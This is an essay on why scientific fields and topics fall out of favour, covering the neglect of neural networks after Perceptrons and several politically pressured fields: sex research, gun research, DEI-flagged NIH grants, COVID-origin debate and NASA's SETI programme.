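Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that people came to believe Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end because of the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authority and system for distributing resources. Their theorems did not settle whether neural networks were a dead end, but the people in a position to treat the question as closed had an interest in doing so.

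The evidence supports this account of how readers stretched the book's conclusions, but the account explains the field's decline less convincingly. Olazaran works in a school of sociology that rules out technical superiority as an explanation for how a controversy ends, so he could hardly have concluded that neural networks lost because they worked badly. Yet some of his interviews support that conclusion. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, said that a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day.

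Minsky and Papert later described their part differently. In 1981 Minsky said the book had stopped papers on perceptrons because it was "too good" and left students nothing to do. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history put him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences. He said AI researchers had seized on the book as proof against neural networks in general, though more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. By then neural networks were returning, and both men had an obvious reason to play down their part in the exclusion. Bottou (2017), in a foreword to a new edition, thinks it is more useful to ask what they had understood that neural network researchers still did not.

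### Out of the textbooks, into other departments

Students in the 1970s and 1980s mostly learned AI from people who had already taken a side on neural networks. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. Their eight authors all held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Patrick Winston's book, the most widely used of the seven, never mentioned neural networks. In her 1983 textbook, the main rival to Winston's, Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences, saying that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not "met with any degree of success". Haigh quotes the passage in Communications of the ACM.

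Rich's statement was too broad, since Widrow's rule was working well in telephone equipment. But few computer science students would have heard of that. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who learned AI from Rich's book, went back to the references of the period. He found perceptrons mentioned in one large survey of the field, but only as a method of pattern recognition.

The exclusion was much weaker elsewhere. Pattern recognition had long been a separate research community, based mostly in engineering schools. At the University of Manchester, the neural network specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States worked on neural networks through the 1970s. So did Leon Cooper, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on superconductivity and had little reason to worry about what AI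 professors thought. Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

Psychologists helped solve the problem that had stopped Rosenblatt. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on back-propagation, a way to train hidden units. A unit with a sharp threshold gives no clue about how to improve, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves its output the same. Back-propagation uses units that respond smoothly, so that a slight change in any weight slightly changes the error in the network's final answer. The method measures that error and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed. It then changes every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error E:

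new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight w, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over many examples can train the hidden unit in the XOR network, and much larger networks too.

Bell Labs soon used back-propagation to read handwritten digits, with training data from the US Postal Service. By 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used its technology. Yann LeCun, who had taken up neural networks as a student in Paris, helped develop it. Scientists in the 1980s considered neural networks "taboo", according to a *Financial Times* profile quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026). A commenter there doubted this, since Bell Labs had hired LeCun to work on them. The objection is fair, because although the subject was unwelcome in many AI departments, a researcher could build a good career on it in an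 industrial laboratory or an engineering school.

### Out of favour again

Neural networks were very popular in the early 1990s and had their own annual conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). Then people at that conference lost interest in them too. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that the organisers of NIPS 2000 had pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines", a newer classification method, were more likely to be.

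That correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Researchers who wrote weaker papers may have been more likely to work on a familiar method, and Simard and colleagues don't say how large the correlation was. But they also had evidence against the fashion. They trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. It misread 0.4 per cent of the test digits, the best result at the time. The best earlier figure they list is 0.6 per cent, for a support vector machine.

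Much of that improvement came from the training data. Simard and colleagues had warped the digits to imitate the small irregular movements of a hand, which gave the network many more examples to learn from. When they used only simple distortions such as rotation and skewing, as the support vector machine's designers had, their network also had an error rate of 0.6 per cent. So on this test, with comparable data, neural networks were as good as the method that had replaced them, but no better.

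Reviewers also had a theoretical reason to prefer support vector machines, the newer method. Training one is a convex problem, which means roughly that the error forms a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom. The error of a neural network has many valleys, and nobody could guarantee that back-propagation would find a good one. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, says that researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. LeCun was on the losing side of this dispute, but the digit results support him. Simard and colleagues add a more practical reason, that people thought training a network took "arcane black magic".

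### Deep learning

Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme he led for researchers who still believed in neural networks, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. The funding was modest, but the programme gave them colleagues and regular meetings when the main conferences offered little encouragement.

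Neural network researchers called their work "deep learning", after the many layers between a network's input and output. The name helped separate it from a discredited predecessor, but it also described a real difference from Rosenblatt's machine. The researchers had long worked under names other than AI, and by then the separation from AI was mutual. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that when Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to help select the papers, but few were interested.

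In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. The team's network, AlexNet, missed the right answer with all five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Some rivals used specialised methods that their designers had refined for years. AlexNet was a larger version of the networks that had read digits, and it ran on graphics processors, cheap chips that do many calculations at once.

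A lead of almost eleven percentage points was hard to explain away, and investors and other researchers quickly turned to neural networks. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award.

### Who was out of favour afterwards

In *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2019) looked for signs that reviewers now favoured neural networks. They compared the words used in the titles, abstracts and introductions of accepted and rejected papers, drawing on 12,364 papers, most of them from 2007 to 2017. Words such as "neural", "gradient" and "train" were associated with acceptance, while "logic", "rule" and "knowledge" were among those associated with rejection.

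The evidence for this apparent reversal of the 2000 pattern is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because most of the papers had no record of the reviewers' decision. The dataset's compilers matched papers in a public archive with the published programmes of major conferences, and classed those they could not match as probably rejected. A logic paper sent to a specialist journal could therefore count as a rejection. Only one group of 427 papers, from a 2017 conference on neural networks and related methods, had recorded decisions, and in that group the words predicted the outcome little better than chance.

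Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also note that reviewers may have valued high scores on standard tests, which neural networks were achieving. They would then have been judging results, even if this put researchers working on logic at a disadvantage. The study's findings are consistent with either a new prejudice or a reasonable preference.

### Whether the neglect was reasonable

Researchers in the 1960s had good reasons not to build bigger perceptrons. Nobody could train the hidden layers, and the hardware was expensive. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a neural network needs many connections working in parallel, while designers of early computers saved money by reusing a small amount of circuitry. Even in 2003, Simard and colleagues gave faster hardware as a likely reason for their success. Their computers were about 30 times as fast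 as those used in similar experiments eight years earlier. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody could have collected in 1969.

But researchers could search for a training rule with mathematics and small experiments, without a giant machine. Paul Werbos described a form of back-propagation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, twelve years before the *Nature* article, and hardly anyone in AI noticed. If they had, cheque-reading machines might have come somewhat earlier. Image recognition on the scale of AlexNet would still have had to wait for the chips and photographs it depended on. So the first exclusion probably delayed the field's ideas by several years, not by the full 43 between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet.

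The second exclusion is harder to defend. By 2000 a training method existed, commercial machines were using it, and neural networks were among the best performers on a public test. Support vector machines were easier to train and came with better guarantees, so it was sensible to prefer them for many purposes, but less sensible to stop working on neural networks for that reason.

People who want a hearing for an unpopular idea often cite neural networks. The example is true, but it is weak evidence of how often unpopular ideas turn out to be right, because people remember the neglected fields that succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have avoided 200 fields and that four of them were sound. If writers retell the history of three of the sound fields and only six of the other 196, a third of the stories will be about vindication, although only 2 per cent of the fields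 were sound. Engineers largely gave up analogue computers in the mid-1960s, just as neural network research was declining, but nobody tells that story as a warning against closed minds. Artificial life, the attempt to evolve self-reproducing programs, caused excitement in the early 1990s and then faded as a field, and it is rarely mentioned either.

Supporters of neural networks could also enter a public competition with fixed rules, where even a sceptic who had never trusted Hinton could count the errors. Many avoided topics lack this advantage, and advocates of cold fusion still have no comparable result.

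## How partisan conflict changes what scientists study

Neural network researchers lost their funding mostly to rivals in their own field, but politicians can also make a topic risky, sometimes without cutting its budget. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked a set of health grants by name. None of the grants lost funding, but many recipients changed how they described their work, and some changed what they studied.

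### The grants list of 2003

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants. Four of them paid for research on sexual behaviour, including a study of sexuality in ageing men. Toomey said they deserved taxpayers' money much less than research on devastating diseases did. The amendment failed by two votes.

In October other Republicans asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. The next day a committee staffer sent his office the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore it. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list anyway, and the reviewers found them all scientifically sound.

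The sociologist Joanna Kempner then asked the scientists how the affair had affected their work. For *The Chilling Effect*, she interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006. She used the interviews to write a survey for all 162 people whose grants had been attacked, and 82 replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
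| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed job or country, or left academic research | 4 people |

Kempner writes in her summary that a quarter of the group eliminated whole topics, but that figure includes the 7 per cent who only reframed their studies. The words scientists removed included "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One scientist who studied sex workers began describing them as "women at risk". Another switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in monogamous marriages. Of the four who changed careers, two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

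More than half of the researchers thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner explains this difference by saying that they expected careful wording to protect them. All but eight had already reapplied to the NIH, often after NIH staff advised them to change the wording of their applications.

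The attack made a minority more committed to their work. Ten per cent were proud to be on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a badge of honour and resolved to finish the work, though they too disguised parts of it.

Nobody lost a grant, so the scientists were responding to a penalty they expected. The survey is less reliable on how many did so, because half of those invited did not reply. About 42 people reported removing words. The true share could be anywhere from 26 per cent, if none of the 80 who didn't reply had done the same, to 75 per cent, if all of them had. Kempner saw signs of bias in both directions, since three people refused an interview for fear of a subpoena and eight were eager to talk.

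Kempner also had no control group of similar scientists whom Congress had left alone. Applicants always adjust their proposals to suit funders, and the Bush administration was putting pressure on sex research in other ways at the time. She counted only changes that people blamed on this controversy, but they were recalling their reasons two or three years later.

A search of the NIH's grants database can't fill these gaps, because a drop in the number of abstracts containing "gay" could mean either that the NIH is funding less research on gay men or that the same scientists are avoiding the word. Kempner also surveyed only people whose grants had come under attack, so she could not measure a chilling effect in the strict sense, which is self-censorship that spreads to scientists whose grants were not attacked.

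### Gun research after 1996

American gun research stalled under a law that did not forbid it. In 1993 researchers funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, reported that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association accused the CDC of presenting a campaign for gun control as science. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment, named after the Arkansas Republican Jay Dickey, to the agency's budget law. The amendment barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to advocate or promote gun control. Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on gun research the year before.

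The amendment left research legal but didn't define where research ended and advocacy began. A finding that guns make homes more dangerous could easily look like an argument for gun control. Public health research on guns stalled, according to The Verge (2019), although some work continued at the Department of Justice. In 2013, after a gunman murdered 26 people, most of them young children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama told the CDC to research gun violence and asked Congress for $10 million to fund it. The House refused, and The Verge reports that the CDC kept avoiding the subject.

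By then Congress had applied the same restriction to the NIH, which read it less strictly and continued to fund gun research. So the wording of the law can't fully explain the CDC's caution. The CDC had already lost money over gun research once, and its managers had good reason to fear losing more.

The gun industry disputes that there was any ban. In a 2018 post quoted by TheBlaze, the National Shooting Sports Foundation pointed out that the CDC had continued to study topics such as guns and suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges and gun violence in Wilmington, Delaware. The foundation is right that the law did not ban research, and these studies show that the CDC never gave up the subject entirely. But the agency could have published a few such studies while still avoiding the questions most likely to anger Congress.

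David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated the shortfall in gun violence research in a 2017 *JAMA* paper. They used the number of people killed by each leading cause of death in the United States to predict how much research it would attract. On that basis, they predicted that gun violence research would receive about $1.4 billion in federal money between 2004 and 2015. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of the prediction, and researchers published about 4.5 per cent of the predicted number of papers.

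These figures show how little money there was, but they do not measure the effect of the Dickey Amendment. Funding depends on more than the number of deaths, including how expensive the studies are and whether anyone has a promising idea. Research on falls, which no lobby was trying to stop, received even less money per death than research on guns.

Gun research became respectable again partly because some of the original opponents changed sides. In 2012 Dickey and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre during the original dispute, wrote an article calling for the research to resume. In 2018 Congress clarified that the amendment did not prohibit research, and for 2020 it provided $25 million, shared between the CDC and the NIH, half what the Democrats had asked for. The two agencies have since made dozens of awards, according to a letter to Congress from supporters of the funding,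 published by the American neurosurgeons' association (AANS).

The Dickey Amendment is still in force, and the House Appropriations Committee listed keeping it as an achievement of the 2026 spending law. In June 2026 the same committee advanced a 2027 bill that would remove the entire $25 million, according to *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026), a statement by Giffords, which campaigns against gun violence. Researchers can now get federal grants to study guns, but Congress could end those grants in a single budget vote.

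### Grants cancelled and reworded since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and federal agencies began cancelling research grants in large numbers. The NIH terminated roughly 2,200 (CIDRAP, *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 by January 2026.

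After researchers at the University of California sued, four agencies told the court they had used keyword lists to choose which grants to cancel, without assessing each one individually. The NSF took its terms, including "injustice", "historically" and "minority", from a report by Senator Ted Cruz, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*. The Defense Department also searched for "climate change" and "decarbonization".

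Congress rejected the president's proposal to cut the NIH's budget by nearly 40 per cent for 2026 and raised the agency's overall budget by about 1 per cent, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

Many other scientists kept their grants on condition that they rewrote them. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that used it but did not support DEI activities. In R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026), Jenna Norton, an NIH program officer speaking for herself, said that staff received spreadsheets of flagged grants and had to ask the scientists to renegotiate the wording. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has denied this. According to Jeremy Berg's account in Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), he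 told a program officer who asked about it at a meeting that there was no banned word list and that such requests were against his orders.

A scientist who deletes a word because the NIH won't otherwise fund her is following an instruction, not censoring herself. Some medical researchers told Reuters that NIH officials had told them to drop such language, while others said they had done so on their own to improve their chances of funding (Medthority, 2025). The resulting abstracts look the same, so word counts can't distinguish the two.

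BMJ Group describes a study of 17,701 new NIH grants from 2024 and 2025. Words on lists that news reports linked to the crackdown became 25 per cent less common between January 2024 and June 2025. The steepest fall, by about half, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. Scientists write their applications months before an award, so few could have reacted to the election in time, even though the fall looks like they were anticipating trouble.

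Later editing may explain part of the early fall. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of the same NIH projects in successive years, using a list of 235 terms that the NIH reportedly screens for. Among awards that contained such terms and had received their next year's money before Trump's inauguration, 22.8 per cent had a changed summary, compared with 0.8 per cent of other awards. Someone had evidently revised the summaries afterwards. The public database does not keep the old text or the date of an edit, so an abstract filed under November 2024 may contain wording from 2025.

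Of 5,461 continuing projects with at least one of the terms in 2024, 39.7 per cent had none in 2025. The year before, 4 of 5,242 projects had lost all their terms. Phrases such as "a minority of cells" almost always survived, so whoever made the edits was reading for meaning. Projects funded more than 90 days late were about twice as likely to lose every term as those funded on time. This suggests that many scientists changed their wording in negotiation with the NIH, though Xie and colleagues could not see who had made any particular edit.

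To see whether the research itself had changed, reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. They found that 49 had also recast an aim or another part of the study concerning that group. By September 2026, only 4.5 per cent of the clinical trials linked to such projects had ended early or paused, compared with 2.5 per cent of those linked to projects with unchanged summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. New trials that named the group were about equally common in both sets of projects. Less than two years is too short to tell whether scientists are proposing different studies.

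The edits also distorted the government's figures. The NIH uses software to calculate its spending on minority health from grant descriptions. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4 per cent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with only 15.7 per cent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The NIH's published total for minority health fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. In the sample that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the fall came from projects the NIH was still funding. Kempner had warned in 2008 that disguised abstracts would make such trends impossible to follow.

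Rewording did less to protect research on sexual and gender minorities, the subject of many of the grants attacked in 2003. The NIH terminated, at least temporarily, 46.7 per cent of awards that named these groups, compared with 4.8 per cent of all awards. Most of the difference remained after Xie and colleagues accounted for the number of listed terms in each award. Many of the grants may since have been reinstated.

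In June 2025 a federal judge struck down the NIH's instructions and ordered it to restore the grants. The Supreme Court blocked the order to restore them but let the rest of the ruling stand. The NIH has since issued new guidance, and in September 2026 researchers sued over its keyword screening, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process* (2026). One of them, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, says in the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026) that she can no longer describe her work on sexual harassment accurately. Few projects have restored the deleted words so far. Of 200 projects that had stopped naming a population and had a new record for 2026, only three named it again.

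### Economists who had little to lose

Economics is a better field for testing self-censorship because most economists have no federal grant, and they post their papers online before any journal or agency has approved them. For *Science under Threat?* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer collected 28,081 of these working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They searched the abstracts for 197 words that agencies had reportedly flagged in early 2025. Because "equity" in economics often means shares and "race" can mean a competition, they used a language model to pick out the uses that concerned gender, race or the environment.

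They then compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. The two groups had used the words at similar rates until 2024. If economists were reacting to political pressure, those at the more dependent universities should have cut back more:

Effect = (change at dependent universities) − (change at other universities)

The result was a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the share of papers using a flagged word in one of these senses, which would be considerable because only about 11 per cent of all the papers did so. Lost grants can't explain much of the fall, because only 17.7 per cent of the American papers acknowledged any federal money, and the fall was not confined to those papers. Senior economists cut back about as much as junior ones. Tenure had likewise made little difference to the psychologists who feared repercussions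 for their views.

But the estimate is fragile. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. When Rohner and colleagues classified each economist by her own university instead of by where most of her co-authors worked, the fall shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Their February 2026 draft, which used fewer papers and a narrower measure of dependence on federal money, had put the fall at 7.5 points. The evidence favours some self-censorship among people whom nobody had attacked, but the effect is probably much smaller than the February draft suggested.

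About half of the fall came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment. Economists may have been dropping topics as well as words, but the figure for those papers alone is too uncertain to be sure.

The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while the phrase "extreme weather" became more common. Grist (2026) attributes the fall partly to the NSF approving fewer climate grants and partly to scientists avoiding the term "climate change". Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, said he had started to write about "weather extremes" in his proposals.

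Supporters of the crackdown think the earlier language was the real distortion. Jonah Davids of DeepAudit, a group that analysed NSF grants back to 1990, told the Washington Free Beacon, in *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, that the administration was correcting politicised research. The NIH's records offer some support for this view. The share of new NIH awards containing one of the 235 screened terms rose from 6.4 per cent in 2015 to 15.8 per cent in 2024, and individual scientists who had rarely used the terms began to use them more. Some were probably writing what they thought funders wanted, and deleting that language need not change the research.

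But other words described who was in a study. In trials linked to awards that named Black people in the title, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher than in other trials. Removing the group's name from such a grant takes away information that doctors and other researchers need.

### The origin of COVID-19

A hypothesis can also get a bad reputation because of a politician who supports it. COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city that had both a market selling live wild animals and a laboratory studying bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The virus may have spread to people from animals, or it may have escaped in a research accident. Even if it escaped, it may not have been engineered, since the laboratory also collected natural viruses.

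In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned as conspiracy theories any suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The letter did not disclose that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March, five virologists argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody had deliberately engineered the virus and that no laboratory scenario was plausible. On 30 April, President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from the institute, but that he wasn't allowed to reveal the evidence.

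Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, argued in May 2020 that scientists should consider a laboratory origin. A year later she told NBC News that others had not publicly called for an investigation because they were afraid of being associated with Trump and of becoming a tool for racists. Morris's model predicts this kind of silence when people expect only partisans to speak up. Chan knew the people involved, but she was describing other people's motives and had a side in the dispute. Nobody surveyed virologists at the time to find out how many had these fears.

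The letter and the *Nature Medicine* paper both came before Trump's statement, so they can't have been responses to it. They may still have been responses to politics, since the Republican senator Tom Cotton had already raised the possibility of a laboratory origin.

Some of the authors were less certain in private than in print. In July 2026 the Republican senator Rand Paul released messages that the *Nature Medicine* authors had exchanged. In June 2020 the lead author, Kristian Andersen, wrote that he had become less confident in the paper's firm wording about engineering, though he still believed in a natural origin. According to Cumhuriyet's *Covid'in kökeni tartışmasında yeni belgeler* (2026), he reportedly gave a laboratory-related origin a 30 per cent chance, while his co-author Edward Holmes put it first at 20 and later at 10 per cent. The paper conveyed too little of this doubt,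 and its readers would have guessed much lower figures. But the messages also show that the authors were weighing evidence, with detailed arguments about the virus's biology. Holmes pointed out, for example, that many natural viruses have the feature that most worried Andersen.

The question became respectable in the spring of 2021, after Trump had left office. In May, 18 scientists, including Chan, published a letter in *Science* that asked for a proper investigation of both possibilities. President Biden ordered a review by the intelligence agencies the same month. Little new evidence for a laboratory accident had appeared, so the change was probably due in large part to the question now coming from scientists and Biden rather than Trump.

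One of the 18, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, went on to study the question and came to favor the market as the origin. He and his colleagues reported in 2022 that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and later that genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals were found in the same part of it. Worobey told NPR that if the virus had come from the laboratory, the chance of such a cluster arising there by coincidence was 1 in 10,000. Fear of being linked to Trump is unlikely to explain his conclusion, since he had publicly asked for both possibilities to be considered.

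NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study the origins of pandemics mostly agree with him and call the evidence for an animal origin overwhelming. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group judged that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that the question would remain unresolved without more data. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

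American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. According to a January 2025 memo quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* (2026), the CIA and the Department of Energy favoured a research-related accident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured an animal origin. Some scholars also think the evidence points to a laboratory. In *Open the Files* (Common Dreams, 2026), two of them call for an independent inquiry with the power to demand American records.

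The White House now presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, so an American virologist who argues for a market origin contradicts the government that funds much of her field. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth, told NPR that many colleagues think funding cuts and the continuing dispute are already holding back research on how to prevent the next pandemic. Records showing that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus, or a close relative of it, before the outbreak would be strong evidence for a leak. The World Health Organization's experts asked for more of the information they needed to assess a leak, but China has not provided it.

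## Why officials and funders keep away from some topics

Sex research and gun research had organised opponents. A government programme can also lose its funding because politicians find it funny, and the officials responsible for it often have little to gain by defending it.

A scientist who studies an odd question may get the credit if she turns out to be right, but the official who funds her gets little of it. If journalists ridicule the work, the official has to answer for it at the next budget hearing. If the official turns the work down and the subject proves important, everyone bears the loss, probably long after the official has left office, and few people will connect it with that decision.

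Price's case for investigating unlikely warnings compared the cost of investigating with the expected loss from not doing so. An official who thought only of her career would count only the chance that the disaster happens during her term and the blame she would receive for it. The NASA astronomer David Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, estimates that an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe hits the Earth once or twice per million years. The chance of that during a four-year term is at most about 8 in a million. Even if a search for asteroids were certain to prevent the disaster, she would gain from funding it only if the blame would hurt her at least about 125,000 times as much as the ridicule for doing so. The search could still be worthwhile for the public, which faces the danger for far longer than four years.

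Few officials are that selfish, but they notice what happens to their colleagues. As vice president, Dan Quayle told a meeting of aerospace engineers that he was concerned about asteroid impacts. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) records that columnists and humorists mocked him, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged the speech.

Politicians, by contrast, have an incentive to joke about such topics. Congressional staff told Veggeberg (*NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*) that mocking a programme about aliens was an easy way for representatives to get their names in print. They didn't need an expert's support to do this, whereas the British boards that turned down AI proposals after Lighthill's report could cite one.

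### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly consists of listening with radio telescopes for signals that no natural source could produce. Stephen Garber recounts the history of the American government's programme in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). NASA began funding studies in the 1975 budget year, with $140,000.

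By then the subject already looked extravagant. In 1971 engineers in a summer study at a NASA research centre had designed an array of up to 1,000 radio dishes, each 100 metres across, at a cost of $6 billion to $10 billion. They planned to build it in stages and search after each one, so a single dish costing a few million dollars might have been enough. But their report included a striking picture of the complete array. John Billingham, who started NASA's programme and had asked for the picture, writes in the same book that many people saw the picture and the price and read no further.

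In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave SETI a "Golden Fleece", his award for wasting taxpayers' money. Three years later he sponsored an amendment that cut its funding from $1.9 million to zero for 1982. The astronomer Carl Sagan met with him and convinced him that the science was sound. Proxmire agreed to stop opposing it, and Congress provided $1.8 million for 1983.

The jokes returned when NASA was ready to start searching and needed more money. For 1991 the administration asked for $12 million, up from $4.2 million. Silvio Conte, a Republican congressman, said he didn't want to spend millions looking for aliens when a supermarket tabloid would report on them for 75 cents. Congress approved most of the money, but the programme was now large enough to attract attention. It moved from NASA's life sciences division to the division that explored the solar system, and in 1992 it was renamed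 the High-Resolution Microwave Survey, which didn't mention aliens.

NASA started the survey on 12 October 1992 and planned to spend $100 million on it over ten years. One team used the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico to listen to nearby Sun-like stars, while another scanned the whole sky from California at lower sensitivity.

The celebrations may have helped to end the survey. KQED suggests that Senator Richard Bryan, a Democrat from Nevada, learned of them from the *New York Times*. At a later hearing he told NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, that something in the budget didn't pass "the smell test". On 22 September 1993 Bryan offered a last-minute amendment to cancel the survey, and the Senate accepted it. Negotiators from both houses kept the amendment and left $1 million to close down the programme. Bryan said he hoped this would be the end of "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense".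 NASA's budget table puts its total spending on SETI at $56.9 million, though Billingham puts it at just under $78 million.

Garber argues that NASA's SETI programme was vulnerable partly because it was so small. Even in its best year it received $12.25 million, less than 0.1 per cent of NASA's budget. Its engineers built much of the equipment themselves, so no large contractor had jobs at stake and a reason to lobby for it. Goldin supported it publicly, but NASA had to choose what to defend. The agency had just fought to save its space station, which survived in the House by one vote, and the Hubble telescope still had a faulty mirror. Biologists and astronomers each regarded SETI as somebody else's field, and some planetary scientists didn't want its troubles to taint their own work.

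Bryan also refused to meet anyone from the programme. The astronomer Jill Tarter says that she and her colleagues tried for more than a year to arrange a meeting, and that when his office called at the last minute, nobody from NASA was available. Garber relies heavily on people who worked on SETI, such as Tarter, and gives little of Bryan's side.

The case for Bryan's decision is that nobody could say how likely the search was to succeed. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake had written the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy as a product of seven factors:

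N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets where life appears, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of those where intelligent life develops the technology to communicate. L is how long a civilisation sends signals. Scientists had good data on only one of the seven terms. Overestimating each of the fractions for life, intelligence and technology tenfold makes N a thousand times too large. Drake's own figure was about 10,000, while those who met to discuss the question in 1961 concluded that N could be anywhere from under a thousand to a billion.

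The biologist Ernst Mayr called the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) hopeless because about 50 billion species had evolved on Earth and only one had developed technology. Carl Sagan replied that no such argument could replace looking. The astronomer Robert Rood and a colleague had put the chance of other intelligent life in the galaxy at 3 per cent. Rood later did SETI research himself because he thought a discovery was unlikely but worth searching for.

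A senator could reasonably decide that taxpayers should not pay for a search with unknown odds, especially if private donors would. Donors gave the non-profit SETI Institute $7.5 million to continue the search of nearby stars, and it had observed about 800 of them by 2004, but it had to drop the survey of the whole sky. Bryan's argument about the deficit was weaker, because $12 million made almost no difference to it. Panels of the National Academy of Sciences had also judged the research worthwhile in 1982 and 1991.

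Officials avoided SETI long after the vote. In 1993, the National Science Foundation explicitly banned SETI in its call for proposals. NASA started a large programme in astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, in 1996, but according to Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, NASA did not ask astronomers for SETI proposals. Its managers had learned that the subject could harm them, as the CDC's managers had after the dispute over gun research.

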